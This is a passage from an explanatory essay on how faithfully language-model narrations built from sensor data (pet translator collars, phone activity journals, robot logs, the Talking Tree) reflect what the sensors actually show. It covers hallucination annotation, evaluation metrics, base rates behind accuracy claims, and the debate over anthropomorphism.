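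GPT-4o received the data only as 24 hourly averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1,000, with an instruction to act as a behavioural analyst. MotionTeller then learned to produce GPT-4o's description from all 1,440 minute-by-minute values. Getting up for five minutes at three in the morning would barely change the hourly average, so the description might well omit it, and training a model to reproduce that description would do little to teach it to report such events.

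MotionTeller scored 0.722 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, and 0.924 on BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's internal representations. Its ROUGE-1 score was 7% higher than that of systems that relied on prompting alone. But these scores measure resemblance to reference descriptions written by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o called a stretch of low movement "restful sleep", MotionTeller would score higher for repeating the phrase, although a wrist sensor can't reliably distinguish sleep from lying still. Zhang and colleagues say evaluation should focus on the activity data because GPT-4o's descriptions may be imperfect, so they had reviewers score a sample of 30 descriptions.

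More generally, similarity scores can stay high when a text is on the same topic as its source, and fall only slightly when it includes a small unsupported detail. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) observed this in *Real-World Summarization* with some of the measures they tried on short promotional summaries of hotels. Similarly, a diary about a wolf will resemble other texts about that wolf even if the pups it mentions are invented.

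### Marking the errors

Counting errors directly avoids this problem but creates others. The usual method is *span annotation*, in which a person or a model marks the exact words that are wrong and labels them.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models, as annotators, with paid online workers who had passed a qualification task, using 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football matches. The models agreed only moderately with the workers, though the best models agreed with them about as well as the workers agreed with one another. Annotating a thousand texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with workers.

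The researchers inspected some of the annotations without knowing which model had made them. Across this task and another on propaganda, they accepted 49.5% of the models' annotations as fully correct. They accepted 45% of 108 human annotations on the data-based texts. The samples deliberately included rare error types, so these aren't overall accuracy rates, but they are low for a method meant to provide the correct answers. Some of the models' mistakes came from misreading the data, such as stating that wind speeds were missing when the data included them.

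Even the models' correct annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, or 51% if the labels didn't have to match. Part of the reason for this low overlap must be that people and models marked different stretches of the same sentence. It also suggests that each group misses errors the other finds, in which case a count from either leaves out real errors as well as including false ones.

People find it harder to check a summary against longer data, and a week of accelerometer readings is much longer than a hotel description. Schmidtová and colleagues recruited 124 workers to mark errors in the hotel summaries, and 24% of them passed both attention checks. Experts who reviewed a sample of the marked phrases found no error in slightly more than half. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked information as missing when they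 couldn't find it quickly.

As judges, GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few, although those it marked were real. A reported error rate can therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge. For Qwen3-32B's phone descriptions, Song and colleagues' two judges found 0.49 and 0.10 errors per text.

Rankings of systems are more dependable than error rates. The correlation between those two judges was 0.955 when they compared whole systems and 0.666 when they compared individual texts, because a consistently strict judge still puts the systems in much the same order. A comparison between a first-person narrator and a plain report should therefore use the same judge and the same records for both, rather than error rates from different studies.

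### Safe texts that say little

A model can also lower its error count by writing less. Song and colleagues print an error-free caption for a long series on COVID-19 vaccination in Thailand, but it gives only the share vaccinated on the first and last dates. A wolf's diary that said only "I was on the east bank at half past midnight" could likewise avoid errors by leaving out the rest of the wolf's movements.

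For this reason, Song and colleagues had both judges rate *coverage*, or how much of the important content a text includes, from 1 to 5. A side experiment shows why this rating is needed. When they trained the large model on restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG, its errors in phone descriptions fell from 0.65 to 0.39 per text, but its coverage also fell, from 3.23 to 2.43.

Averaged over the domains, the distilled model covered more than the untrained model of the same size. But on weather, coverage fell from 2.78 to 2.57 in GPT-5.1's ratings and from 2.55 to 2.52 in Gemini's, so a small part of the improvement there may come from saying less.

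A diary can leave out most readings but not the gaps, so a coverage score for diaries would have to measure specifically whether they mention missing fixes.

### Where annotators disagree

To check the judges, three of the researchers involved in Song and colleagues' study marked 240 texts by hand. They worked on 12 inputs per domain, chosen to include all the error types, with texts from four systems. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), varied with the label:

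| Label | Comparing systems | Comparing single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Not checkable | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Misleading | -0.07 | 0.03 |

In the column for systems, people seem to agree much more about contradictions than about unsupported claims. For single texts, agreement on the two is about equal, and it is very low only for "misleading". So, at least in this material, a person can recognise an unsupported claim about as reliably as a wrong fact, but three people may still disagree about which system makes more unsupported claims.

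The model judges disagreed more sharply. On the same 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 80 phrases as not checkable and 35 as misleading, while Gemini marked 25 as not checkable and 95 as misleading. Most of the gap in misleading phrases came from the weather reports, where GPT-5.1 found 7 and Gemini found 57.

Unsupported claims are harder to verify than contradictions because an annotator has to search all the data and find nothing, rather than point to a reading that the text contradicts. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, tested how well GPT-5.1 could find both kinds of error when prompted. They took matching pairs of facts and text, then either deleted a fact from the data, which left an unsupported claim in the text, or altered a fact, which created a contradiction. The model's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale up to 100, was 78 for contradictions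 and 18 for unsupported claims.

The gap is partly due to the scoring. GPT-5.1 had to write each error as a fact in the dataset's exact format, which was easier for contradictions because it could copy most of the fact from the data. Models that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained for the task scored 67 to 82 on unsupported claims, but these were artificial errors of the kind the models had trained on. On real restaurant descriptions with human labels, the same models scored only 19 to 24 for spotting added content. These low scores may be due as much to the human labels as to the models, because the annotators agreed only slightly more than chance on what was "added" (alpha 0.10).

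Annotators had already disagreed about hallucinations in SHROOM, a 2024 competition to detect them in translations, paraphrases and definitions. Five annotators labelled each text, and the organisers scored the competing programs partly on how well they predicted the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. Like SHROOM, one of the hotel studies by Schmidtová and colleagues kept the information about disagreement that a majority vote would discard. That study had about 20 usable judgements left for each summary.

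A narrator's feelings fall mostly under the labels that annotators disagree about. The wolf's "hungry" is not checkable, but an annotator could call "cold" either not checkable or misleading, because it relates to a real air temperature. A smooth account of the hours without location fixes is misleading at most. One judge could therefore find half a dozen errors in such a diary and another none, even if both read every number correctly.

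Annotation rules partly determine what counts as an error. Song and colleagues gave their judges an example in which calling an actor "popular" is an error, because the data don't mention popularity. By contrast, Schmidtová and colleagues didn't count subjective praise of hotels, such as "a local gem", as an error. The word "hungry" in the wolf's narration is an error under the first rule but might be allowed under the second.

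## What a signal can show about behaviour and feeling

Annotators disagree about "hungry" partly because the word can mean either that an animal's body is short of food or that the animal feels hungry, and each meaning requires different evidence. The claims in a sensor narration fall into four levels, and moving up a level requires additional evidence.

| Level | Example | Evidence that would justify the claim |
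|---|---|---|
| Reading | "I moved" | A comparison of the sensor with a more accurate instrument |
| Behaviour | "I ran" | Video of the same moments, with labels from people who haven't seen the sensor data |
| Bodily state | "I was stressed" | A separate measure of the body, such as stress hormones in saliva |
| Feeling or motive | "I was afraid", "I wanted to get home" | A person's own report or, for an animal, an experiment that makes other explanations unlikely |

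Each step adds a premise, such as "this pattern of acceleration means running", to the background knowledge used to judge entailment. A validation study measures how often such a premise holds.

Errors in the readings carry into the narration. In *PettiChat Pet Translator Review*, Gormly (2026) tried a PettiChat device on GG, an 18-year-old indoor cat, and the app's map put GG in the house next door. A diary based on that location data might wrongly describe a visit to the neighbours.

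### Behaviour from movement

Behaviour is the easiest step to check because a camera can film what an animal does. *Dog's Life* (Ladha and colleagues, 2013) classified 17 activities with about 70% accuracy, using accelerometers on the collars of 18 dogs. Chambers and colleagues (2021) later used video to label collar data in a study of more than 2,500 dogs. Their eating detector had a *sensitivity* of 0.988 (the share of eating cases it detected) and a *specificity* of 0.983 (the share of other cases it correctly classified as not eating).

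Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Eating has a distinctive rhythm, and an eating detector only has to separate it from everything else. Ladha and colleagues' program had to choose among 17 activities.

Behaviour is harder to label in wild animals because researchers can't film them continuously, so biologists often train a classifier on captive animals and apply it to wild ones. Captive wolves rarely chase prey, so the training data contain few examples of the behaviour that matters most in a hunting story. Even a correct "I ran" doesn't establish whether the wolf was chasing, fleeing or playing.

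### Bodily states in people and plants

*cStress* (Hovsepian et al., 2015) trained a stress detector on heart and breathing data from 21 volunteers doing stressful tasks in a laboratory. In a second laboratory group of 26, the detector caught 89% of the stressful periods and gave a false alarm in 5% of the others. Another 20 people then wore the sensors for a week and reported how stressed they felt. The detector's results matched 72% of their reports.

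Daily life accounts for part of the drop, because activities such as climbing stairs also raise the heart rate. The reference for stress also changed, from the task the researchers had set in the laboratory to people's own reports in the field. A person's body can be under strain without the person feeling stressed, so some of the disagreements with those reports may not be errors about the body. When a phone diary includes the sentence "I was stressed", readers have to guess whether it refers to physical strain or to a feeling.

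Plants produce voltage signals too, and biologists know what a few of them do. Mousavi and colleagues (2013) wounded single leaves of thale cress, a small laboratory plant, and measured the voltage on the surface of the other leaves. The voltage changed in the same undamaged leaves that activated a defence hormone, jasmonate. Injecting current produced the hormone's active form without a wound, and plants with two disabled receptor genes had a weaker defence response in distant leaves. Interventions like these are much stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the signal helps to cause the response.

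This supports a claim about a bodily state, roughly "one of my leaves is damaged", in a plant that the researchers had wounded. Outdoors, light, temperature and watering also change a plant's voltage, so an electrode on a tree, like those that supply data to the Talking Tree, detects a change without identifying its cause. Justifying the further claim that a damaged plant is "in pain" would require a test for feeling in plants, and no such test is generally accepted.

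### Feelings without a self-report

Animals can't report how they feel, but experiments can provide indirect evidence. Mendl and colleagues (2010) taught 24 shelter dogs that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another was empty, then put the bowl somewhere in between. Dogs that had shown more signs of distress when left alone went to the ambiguous bowl more slowly, as if they expected it to be empty. In people, pessimism of this kind often accompanies anxiety and low mood. The experiment doesn't prove what the dogs felt, but it provides evidence other than barking for calling them "anxious".

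Experiments can also test motives. If a cat is meowing at a closed door because it wants to leave, opening the door should stop the meowing. *Meow-Omni 1* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an animal's intention as the inner drive that would determine its next action if nothing constrained it.

Researchers study calls between animals with playback experiments, in which they broadcast a recorded call and watch how other animals react. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes one with bottlenose dolphins in Florida. Laela Sayigh's team had identified 20 whistles that several dolphins shared, and played recordings underwater while drones filmed from above. Playback tests how a call affects its listeners, so it provides evidence about the call's function, and only indirectly about the caller's feelings.

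Most programs that recognise emotion in pet sounds rest on weaker evidence, because someone has to decide the right answer for each recording. One solution is to label each recording with the situation in which it was made. Ntalampiras and colleagues (2019) recorded cats being brushed, waiting for food or isolated in an unfamiliar place, and their best program identified the situation from the meow about 96% of the time. The researchers knew each cat's situation but not what it felt, and one cat may enjoy being brushed while another only tolerates it.

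Huang and Situ (2025), in *Beyond Discrete Categories*, instead compute the right answers from the sound. They describe each of 42,553 recordings, which cover several dog breeds, by two numbers from emotion research. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant and *arousal* from calm to excited. Arousal comes from loudness alone. Valence combines an acoustic score $s$, based on pitch-related features and loudness, with a preset adjustment $b$ for the emotion category that the recording already has:

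$$\text{valence} = s + b$$

The result is limited to between -1 and 1. The adjustment is -0.18 for "fearful" and +0.14 for "excited", so a sound with $s = 0$ counts as unpleasant in one category and pleasant in the other. A model trained on these labels reached a correlation of 0.90 with them for valence and 0.72 for arousal. Because a formula produced the labels, these correlations measure how well the model learned the formula. Huang and Situ concede that a dog with separation anxiety may whimper quietly while highly aroused, and the formula would score that dog as calm.

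Huang and Situ also acknowledge the risk of circular reasoning, and ran two checks. Two language models rated 500 recordings from descriptions of acoustic features, and their valence ratings correlated at 0.73 with the labels. This is weak support, because the labels use much the same features. A veterinary behaviourist listened to 200 clips and gave ratings within 0.2 of the labels for 175 of them. This is better evidence, but it shows agreement with how a trained person hears dogs rather than with how the dogs felt. As a next step, Huang and Situ suggest giving a language model the two numbers, with the dog's size and sex, and asking it for "a pet's inner voice". The language model would have to supply almost everything in that voice.

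### Cat intentions with and without a camera

Hu and colleagues' own test has 527 questions, each with four possible intentions, so guessing would score 25%. Their model, Meow-Omni 1, can use video, sound and body data, or any subset of them:

| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sound | 51.88% |
| Body data | 55.63% |
| Sound and body data | 54.95% |
| Video | 69.97% |
| All of these | 71.16% |

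A collar with a microphone and a motion sensor is similar to the case in the third row, where the model does much better than guessing but still gets nearly half of the four-choice questions wrong. An older acoustic method from Ntalampiras and colleagues scored 36.86%, which suggests that a high score on three situations may not carry over well to a wider range of intentions. A commercial collar could do better with more training data, but its maker would have to provide evidence that it does.

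Hu and colleagues use the purr, which can accompany contentment or severe pain, to explain why body data matter. In principle, signals from inside the body could tell the two apart. However, no existing dataset had video, sound and body data from the same moment, so the researchers matched video and sound of one cat with body data from another session that had the same label. Eight specialists in cat behaviour reviewed the combinations and cut them from 645 to 527. Because the video and body data come from different sessions, the test can't establish whether body signals reveal pain that the cat in the video is hiding. The body data used in training were also accelerometer readings, labelled with what the cat did next, so the model learned to predict behaviour, which the word "intention" overstates.

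In a further experiment, the researchers paired video and sound showing one intention with body data showing another, and sampled ten answers for each of 50 cases. The spread of the answers, measured as entropy, rose from 1.28 bits on matching data to 3.15 bits on conflicting data. The researchers interpret the rise as the model weighing conflicting evidence. But answers split between two intentions would give at most 1 bit, and ten different answers would give 3.32, so the model's answers were nearly all different. That spread could still be useful as a warning to consult a vet, if the device passed the warning on instead of choosing one answer and stating it in the first person.

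### Talking collars from BowLingual to PettiChat

The Japanese toy maker Takara released BowLingual, a device for translating barks, in 2002. ABC News' *Barking Mad?* (2009) covered a later version with speech, BowLingual Voice, which assigned each bark to one of six states: happy, sad, frustrated, threatening, needy or assertive. Kathryn Lord, then a doctoral candidate in evolutionary biology, called it "a cute idea" but objected, "When we say a dog feels something, it's probably not exactly that." Her objection would apply even to a detector that never confused two barks, because a human emotion word may not fit the dog's state.

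The cat app MeowTalk sorts meows into phrases such as "I'm hungry" and "I'm in pain". Scientific American's *What Is Your Cat Trying to Say?* reports that members of the app's team claimed success rates near 90% in 2021. It cautions that the probability scores can reflect how similar a meow is to earlier ones, which doesn't establish what the cat wants.

Personifi AI's Shazam Band spoke aloud from the collar itself. Digital Trends' *I watched an AI collar make a dog talk* reports that it had a motion sensor, GPS, a thermometer and a microphone, along with 27 selectable characters, including a "witty Southern belle" and a "fast-talking mafia boss". (TechRadar's *I've seen the new AI collar that lets your dog talk* gives the number as 25.) Owners could adjust the personality further in the app. The company's chief executive, John McHale, called the result "sentience augmentation", but a character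 that the owner chooses carries no information about the dog.

The demonstrations are also hard to interpret because the collar processes what people say and their tone of voice. When someone asked McHale's dog Roscoe, who had not eaten that morning, about food, a walk and squirrels, the collar's voice replied that Roscoe was hungry, would probably chase the squirrels and was frustrated. A language model could have produced that reply from the questions alone. TechRadar reports that the collar correctly picked up whether the owner was happy or sad, but this does not show whether it can detect a dog's feelings.

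Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, raised the same problem in 1904. He seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until Oskar Pfungst discovered that he was reacting to tiny changes in people's posture and faces when the count reached the right number. McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Dogs That Speak* tells the story as a warning about dogs that press buttons with recorded words. A simple control for a talking collar would be to put it on a cushion and ask the same questions. If it still answered "hungry", that answer would not depend on the dog.

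PettiChat has sold far more widely than a demonstration model. PettiChat's *A Seattle Startup Brings Your Pet to Life on Your Phone* (2026) puts the number in homes at more than 20,000. The company's headline figure is an accuracy of 94.6%, but descriptions of what it measures vary:

- PettiChat's sales page calls it "real-time accuracy in everyday use" and says it beats the 91 to 92% of published studies.
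- Xinhua reports "emotional-context recognition accuracy" of 94.6% for cats and about 92.3% for dogs, from the company's own tests.
- Business Today (2026) has the same two figures as "up to" values.
- 陶 and 王 (2026), in *乐奇Rokid联合Pettichat推出全球首个AI眼镜宠物翻译*, describe a test of acoustic patterns associated with situations, for a device that recognises more than 20 emotions and intentions.

Matching a sound to a situation is far easier than correctly translating a cat at home. IBTimes UK's *Chinese AI Pet Translator Claims 95% Accuracy* points out that the company has published no supporting study or disclosed its test method, sample sizes or definition of accuracy. ThePrint likewise found no third-party verification. The founder, Li Jingyuan, told Xinhua that "translation is not word for word" and that the aim is to help owners tell whether a pet is hungry, playful, unwell or lonely. The sales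 page, however, promises that owners will "understand exactly what your pet is trying to say".

*Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of reporting by The Guardian, quotes scientists who also object to the broader ambition of talking to animals. Stephanie King, who studies dolphins, considers talk of "cracking" animal language misleading, and says that after decades of work scientists still know little about what dolphin sounds mean. Luke Rendell, a marine mammal researcher, warns that the hype has outpaced the science. Neither was discussing pet collars, but there are also few known meanings to test a collar's output against.

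Even a sound accuracy figure would cover only part of a PettiChat message. One that Gormly received began "Quit holding me like that" and then threatened to hide in a corner and ignore the owner for ages. A classifier might output "annoyed", but a language model added the threat and its details, which no list of 20 emotions could validate. Another message expressed affection, although Gormly judged that the cat was meowing to get out of the room where it had eaten. Gormly called such messages "half truths", since the cat did want attention.

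The company's newer feature, PettiLive!, animates a digital pet that runs, eats or sleeps when the real one does. Anyone with a camera could check those behaviours, but the launch announcement gives no accuracy figure for them. The only published figure is for the level that is hardest to verify.

### What 94.6% would mean at home

Suppose that 94.6% is both the sensitivity and the specificity of a detector for one state, such as pain. This is an assumption, because the company has not explained the figure. Suppose too that the pet is in pain in 2% of the clips. The share of alarms that are right is then

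$$\frac{0.946 \times 0.02}{0.946 \times 0.02 + 0.054 \times 0.98} \approx 0.26.$$

Of 10,000 clips, 200 come from a pet in pain, and the detector catches about 189 of them. It also raises about 529 false alarms among the other 9,800, so about three in four "I'm in pain" messages would be false. A device that never reported pain would be useless, yet it would classify 98% of the clips correctly, which is higher than the detector's 94.6% accuracy.

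The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common the state is. If a cat is hungry in 20% of clips, about 81% of the "hungry" alarms are right. For 90% of alarms to be right for the rare state, with the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.8%. So a single accuracy figure is least reassuring for the messages that owners would most want to act on, such as those about pain or illness.

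With more than 20 categories, the company's figure may well be the share of test clips that the system labelled correctly. It would then depend on the mix of clips. A test with many mealtime recordings could produce a high score even if the system often mislabels recordings made at night.

### The dispute over anthropomorphism

People who agree on an animal's behaviour can still disagree about its mind, so better detectors would not settle every question. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out the classic rule against doing this too readily, which is not to explain an action by a higher mental capacity if a lower one is enough. Morgan's dog Tony learned by trial and error to lift the latch of a gate with its head. Morgan had watched Tony put its head through the railings for weeks, lifting the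 latch by accident at first. Someone who saw only the finished skill might have thought the dog understood latches.

Button-pressing dogs are a modern case. Pilcher reports that Federico Rossano's team found dogs react suitably to words such as "outside" whether an owner or a stranger presses the button. Critics answer that this doesn't establish what the word means to the dog. The McGill Office for Science and Society describes a Hungarian experiment in which even dogs gifted at learning words recognised far fewer of them through a popular brand of button, whose speaker loses most high frequencies. A dog may have learned only that pressing the button in a certain place gets the door opened.

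Morgan's rule is less restrictive than it sounds, because he later added that it allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the capacity involved. What counts as "lower" is also unclear, since a long list of separate learned habits may be a more complicated explanation of a dog's behaviour than one simple desire.

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that refusing to see human-like traits in animals is an error too, and called it *anthropodenial*. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour, since otherwise evolution must have produced it in two different ways. The argument is strong for chimpanzees and still gives some support for dogs, which share much of the physiology of fear with people. It doesn't justify reading human thoughts into animals,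 which de Waal also criticised.

Kristin Andrews, a philosopher of animal minds, questions the default set by Morgan's rule. Andrews and Huss (2014) use *anthropectomy* for wrongly denying animals a human characteristic, and argue that science has no general reason to consider this mistake safer than anthropomorphism. In later work, Andrews proposes that researchers start by assuming that all animals are conscious and investigate what their experience is like. Her proposal and Morgan's rule are both starting assumptions rather than findings, so the choice between them depends on which leads to better research and less harmful mistakes.

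Suppose a dog's collar records a loud bang, a burst of running and ten minutes of trembling, and video has validated the detector for each behaviour. Morgan's rule allows the narrator to say "There was a bang, and I ran and trembled", and to go further if other experiments provide evidence that dogs feel fear. De Waal's argument makes "The bang frightened me" a reasonable inference, because a frightened person behaves similarly and dogs are mammals too. Andrews's default allows the narrator to assume that the dog experienced something, but choosing "frightened" over "excited" still requires evidence, such as the dog later avoiding that place. None of these positions supports "I thought you were never coming back", which attributes to the dog a specific belief that nothing in the record indicates.

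Using the word "translation" makes an even stronger claim. In *Listening to animals*, a talk from November 2026, Alcantara and Andrews argue that successful two-way communication would require working out the meaning of animal signals from scratch. This would entail that the animals are rational beings who live in communities with norms. A collar can sort sounds into 20 categories whether or not that is true, and its doing so is no evidence that it is.

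None of the three positions supports the waiting pups as the invented wolf's motive. They differ more over "I was cold". Andrews's default allows us to assume that the wolf experiences something, and de Waal's argument makes it plausible that a mammal feels cold, but neither provides evidence about what a wolf finds cold. Neither argument extends to a tree, because de Waal's depends on close kinship and similar behaviour, and Andrews's assumption is about animals.

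## Who "I" refers to, and whether the text is a report or a story

In ordinary speech "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and speakers usually know better than anyone else how they feel. When a friend says "I was tired", we rarely ask for evidence. A first-person sensor narration invites the same trust, although the subject had no part in choosing the words. How much this matters depends on the subject. The sentence "I needed a rest", for example, makes a different claim for each kind:

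| Subject | What the sentence could mean | Who or what could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone owner | The owner felt tired | The owner |
| Robot | The battery fell to the level at which the program sends the robot to its charger | The robot's log |
| Wolf | The wolf's muscles were fatigued, or the wolf felt tired | A biologist with more data, but not the wolf |
| Tree | Nothing that botanists agree on | A botanist, who could say only that the claim has no basis |

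### Journals that the subject can correct

AutoLife, the system that writes a journal from phone sensors, infers its user's location by having a model that accepts images describe a map of the surrounding 250 metres or so, and a language model interpret the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Further models merge these descriptions, combine them with the motion labels and write the journal. Xu and colleagues tested AutoLife on 58 recordings from volunteers in Hong Kong, averaging 76 minutes each. The volunteers wrote short accounts of what they had done, and the researchers measured how closely the journals resembled those accounts. Claude 3 Opus achieved the best BERTScore F1, 0.704, compared with 0.652 when it received the sensor data without AutoLife's processing.

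The volunteers' accounts are a form of correction by the subject, but the score depends on them only weakly. It hardly changed when the phone collected data every eight minutes instead of every minute. Xu and colleagues report that none of the models hallucinated within AutoLife, but they count a hallucination only when a model ignores the required response format and the program can't extract an answer, so an invented afternoon in the right format would not count.

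The journals did add details to the sensor data. One output mentioned "swimming", which Xu and colleagues call a reasonable speculation from the motion and location. Another said a conference was about connected devices because the phone had detected a Wi-Fi network named "CPS-IoT WEEK 2024". The inference about the conference was good, and the one about swimming may have been too. But a phone lying on a towel records much the same data whether its owner is swimming or asleep beside it, and the owner knows which.

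Zhang, Kojima and D'Alfonso (2024), in *AWARE Narrator and the Utilization of Large Language Models*, left less to the model by using a script for the first step. The script turns each phone event into a line with a time, a sensor and a fixed phrase, such as "Made a phone call to person 6." The events include calls, messages, opened apps, typing, locations and battery changes. Language models then summarise a day's lines or answer questions about them.

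Even fixed phrases can overstate the sensor data. The script labels any speed between 1 and 3 metres per second as running, although many people walk at about 1.4. AutoLife would label the same movement as walking. GPT-4o later listed "walking and running" as a student's physical activity, and the running may have come from this threshold.

The model's own inferences went much further. Using one day of the student's data, GPT-4o described the student as diligent about charging the phone in one answer, and cited a flat battery as a possible sign of poor planning in another. It also suggested that time spent in public plazas might indicate extroversion.

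The student had filled in questionnaires at the end of the week. Three models summarised the days, and each of the three then predicted severity labels for depression, anxiety and stress from each set of summaries. Only one of the 27 labels matched the student's answers, and all nine depression labels were too severe. Predictions for ten mood words, rated from 1 to 5, were closer: 53 of 90 were exact and all but six were within a point. With only one student and one week, we can't tell whether the predictions reflected that student's mood or what a typical student would answer. Zhang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration and leave open whether such psychological insights are valid.

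*DailyLLM* (Tian, Ren and colleagues, 2025) added light, sound, temperature and body signals such as heart rate, all from phone and smartwatch sensors. Fixed thresholds turn some readings into words, so 18 to 26 °C becomes "comfortable". A small fine-tuned model writes the log entries and, every two hours, a summary that can warn the user about prolonged sitting or an unusual pulse.

DailyLLM's BERTScore F1 was 0.835, against 0.704 for AutoLife. But the AutoLife figures are identical to the best ones Xu and colleagues published for their own volunteers, so the two systems were probably not describing the same days. Tian and colleagues also created DailyLLM's test days artificially, by combining separate datasets of locations, movements, sounds and body signals under rules such as an 80% chance of lying down at night. An entry could therefore combine one person's walk with another's pulse,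 and no one had lived the day and could say that the entry was wrong.

To correct the journal, the owner must also read it and remember the day. Tian and colleagues suggest that activity logs could help people with Alzheimer's disease recall their routines, but those users would be among the least able to spot an invented swim. Zhang and colleagues hope that psychiatrists and psychologists will use the narratives. If they do, a clinician might read an inference about anxiety before the patient can dispute it.

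All three systems avoid "I". AutoLife writes about "the user", the models in the AWARE study write about "the student", and DailyLLM addresses its user as "you". This makes it easier to see that the subject did not write the description. If an observer's opinion such as "The student may be anxious" became "I was anxious", it would look like a patient's own report, which clinicians treat as evidence. Rewriting these journals in the first person would therefore make their guesses harder to recognise, even if it added no new ones.

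### Robots and their logs

A robot can't remember its day and object to how it is narrated, but its log may contain the event in its program that made it act. An animal's collar never records what made the animal act.

Garcia Flores, Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Experience Stories*, used a log of completed steps to generate first-person stories about tasks that a service robot, Golem, had just finished. Golem runs programs in SitLog, a language in which the programmer specifies the situations the robot may be in, the events to expect in each and the actions to take. SitLog keeps the completed steps in a task history that other parts of the program can consult (*Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots*, 2020). The stories combine the robot's movements, what its cameras detected and what it did. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, similarly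 proposed that their CoBot robots answer users' questions about logged tasks.

Suppose a robot goes to a table because its camera software reports a cup there. The log supports "I went to the table because I detected a cup", even if the object was a bowl. In that case, "because there was a cup" would be false. "Because I wanted to help you" would be an invention, since the program contains no such motive. We can check the robot's stated reason against the log because a programmer wrote the rule connecting the cup to the movement. Many newer robots choose their movements with neural networks, and their logs may contain images and motor commands but no reason in words.

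RONAR, the household robot's commentary system, relies on a language model to supply the connections. It works in three stages:

1. It selects key events by adding up changes in the camera image and the robot's joints until the total passes a threshold. A change of step in the task plan also counts as a key event.
2. It summarises each event in three parts. One lists nearby objects and their positions, another puts the joint readings into words, and the last describes the plan, including which earlier steps succeeded or failed.
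3. It writes the narration. An alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention, an information mode leaves out numbers, and a debugging mode includes everything.

In the last stage, the model also receives everything it has narrated so far, to avoid repetition:

$$n_t = \text{LLM}(N_{t-1}, s_t \mid m)$$

Here $n_t$ is the new narration, $N_{t-1}$ the earlier ones, $s_t$ the summary of the current event and $m$ the mode. Including the earlier narrations makes the commentary smoother, but a wrong explanation can then enter the prompt for every later narration.

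Wang and colleagues tested RONAR on 70 runs of four household tasks, such as putting a cup in the sink. The runs contained more than 70 failures, and experts had labelled when and why each one happened. RONAR did about 11% better than REFLECT, an earlier system, at explaining failures and at identifying risks beforehand. The joint readings and the plan contributed a good deal to this, since the full system was 19% better at explaining failures than a version with only camera images, and 50% better at locating them in time.

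These results show that a model can often infer the right cause when it has the right data, but its explanation is still an inference rather than a readout of the robot's program. If the gripper loses a cup, the model has to work out from the summaries whether the grip was too weak or the arm was in the wrong place, and it will phrase a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

In a study with 24 participants, RONAR's narrations received an average overall rating of 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for narrations that a language model wrote directly from the raw data. Participants rated how natural, informative and coherent the texts were, but not how accurate they were. A second part of the study is more useful here, because participants had to find and explain four real failures. They were about as accurate with RONAR's interface as with plain video, and took considerably less time.

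A robot's log can also contain an emotion that software assigned to the robot. In *Automatic Diary Generation System including Information on Joint Experiences*, Ichikura, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2023) took a four-legged Spot robot for a walk around the University of Tokyo and had GPT-3 write its diary. During the walk, a researcher typed messages to the robot. Software sorted each message into one of 14 types, replied with a pictogram, and logged a corresponding emotion as the robot's own. One diary includes the words "I was even more happy." The log may well support that sentence, but only because the software had converted the researcher's message into an emotion.

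The same diary reports that the robot succeeded in fetching a toy. In the log, "success" meant only that the software had recognised the toy with a probability above 0.7. A checker who compared the diary with the log would pass both sentences. To find the problem, the checker would have to know how the designers had defined the log entries.

### The Talking Tree

The Talking Tree grew out of an experiment in which Evan Greally, of the advertising agency Droga5, connected a mint plant to a language model. For the horse chestnut in London, a small on-site computer took in the electrical, soil and weather readings, ran the language model and converted speech to text and back. According to Positive News' *Nature's voice?*, the campaign also included trees in Dublin and Austin, and the model received information about the trees' lifespans and histories.

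Much of what visitors heard came from the designers' choices and earlier conversations rather than from the sensors. Greally told Antonov that the team began with a "base personality" and wanted the tree to seem ancient, reflective and perhaps a little cryptic. Dry soil and harsh air might make it sound weary, but the designers chose that link, and no sensor measured weariness. The model also updated its mood and memories as people talked to it, so one visitor's conversation could affect what the next one heard.

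When a producer told the tree that he wanted it to have a future, it replied, "your resolve brings a whisper of hope to my weary branches." The reply fits the man's words and the character, but wind and soil readings are not evidence of hope.

Greally said that the tree had "agency" and that the model was "driven entirely by the tree" instead of by human prompts. But he also described how every interaction shaped it, and acknowledged that we don't fully understand how trees react to their surroundings. His solution was to let the language model help make sense of the signals. The model can't translate them, because if researchers don't know what a change in voltage means, there is no text from which the model could learn it. It can only produce words that would suit a tree in a story.

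The oak in Austin gave a more practical answer when Steve Adler, a former mayor of the city, asked how he might improve its life: "more stable temperatures and consistent moisture would ..." The sensors measured temperature and moisture, so the answer could have been based on the readings, but it is also suitable advice for almost any tree. Without that day's readings, nobody can tell whether the sensors contributed to the answer.

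Nobody could correct the word "weary" the way a botanist with a moisture probe could have corrected a false claim about dry soil. The design also made ordinary errors hard to notice. Strange and unpredictable answers would look like faults in a weather app, but Greally said they made the tree feel real.

### The defence that it is fiction

An obvious objection is that a talking tree is a story. On this view, readers recognise the convention from fables, and fiction can't be unfaithful to the world because it asserts nothing about it. Philip Sidney argued similarly in the sixteenth century that poets never lie because they affirm nothing.

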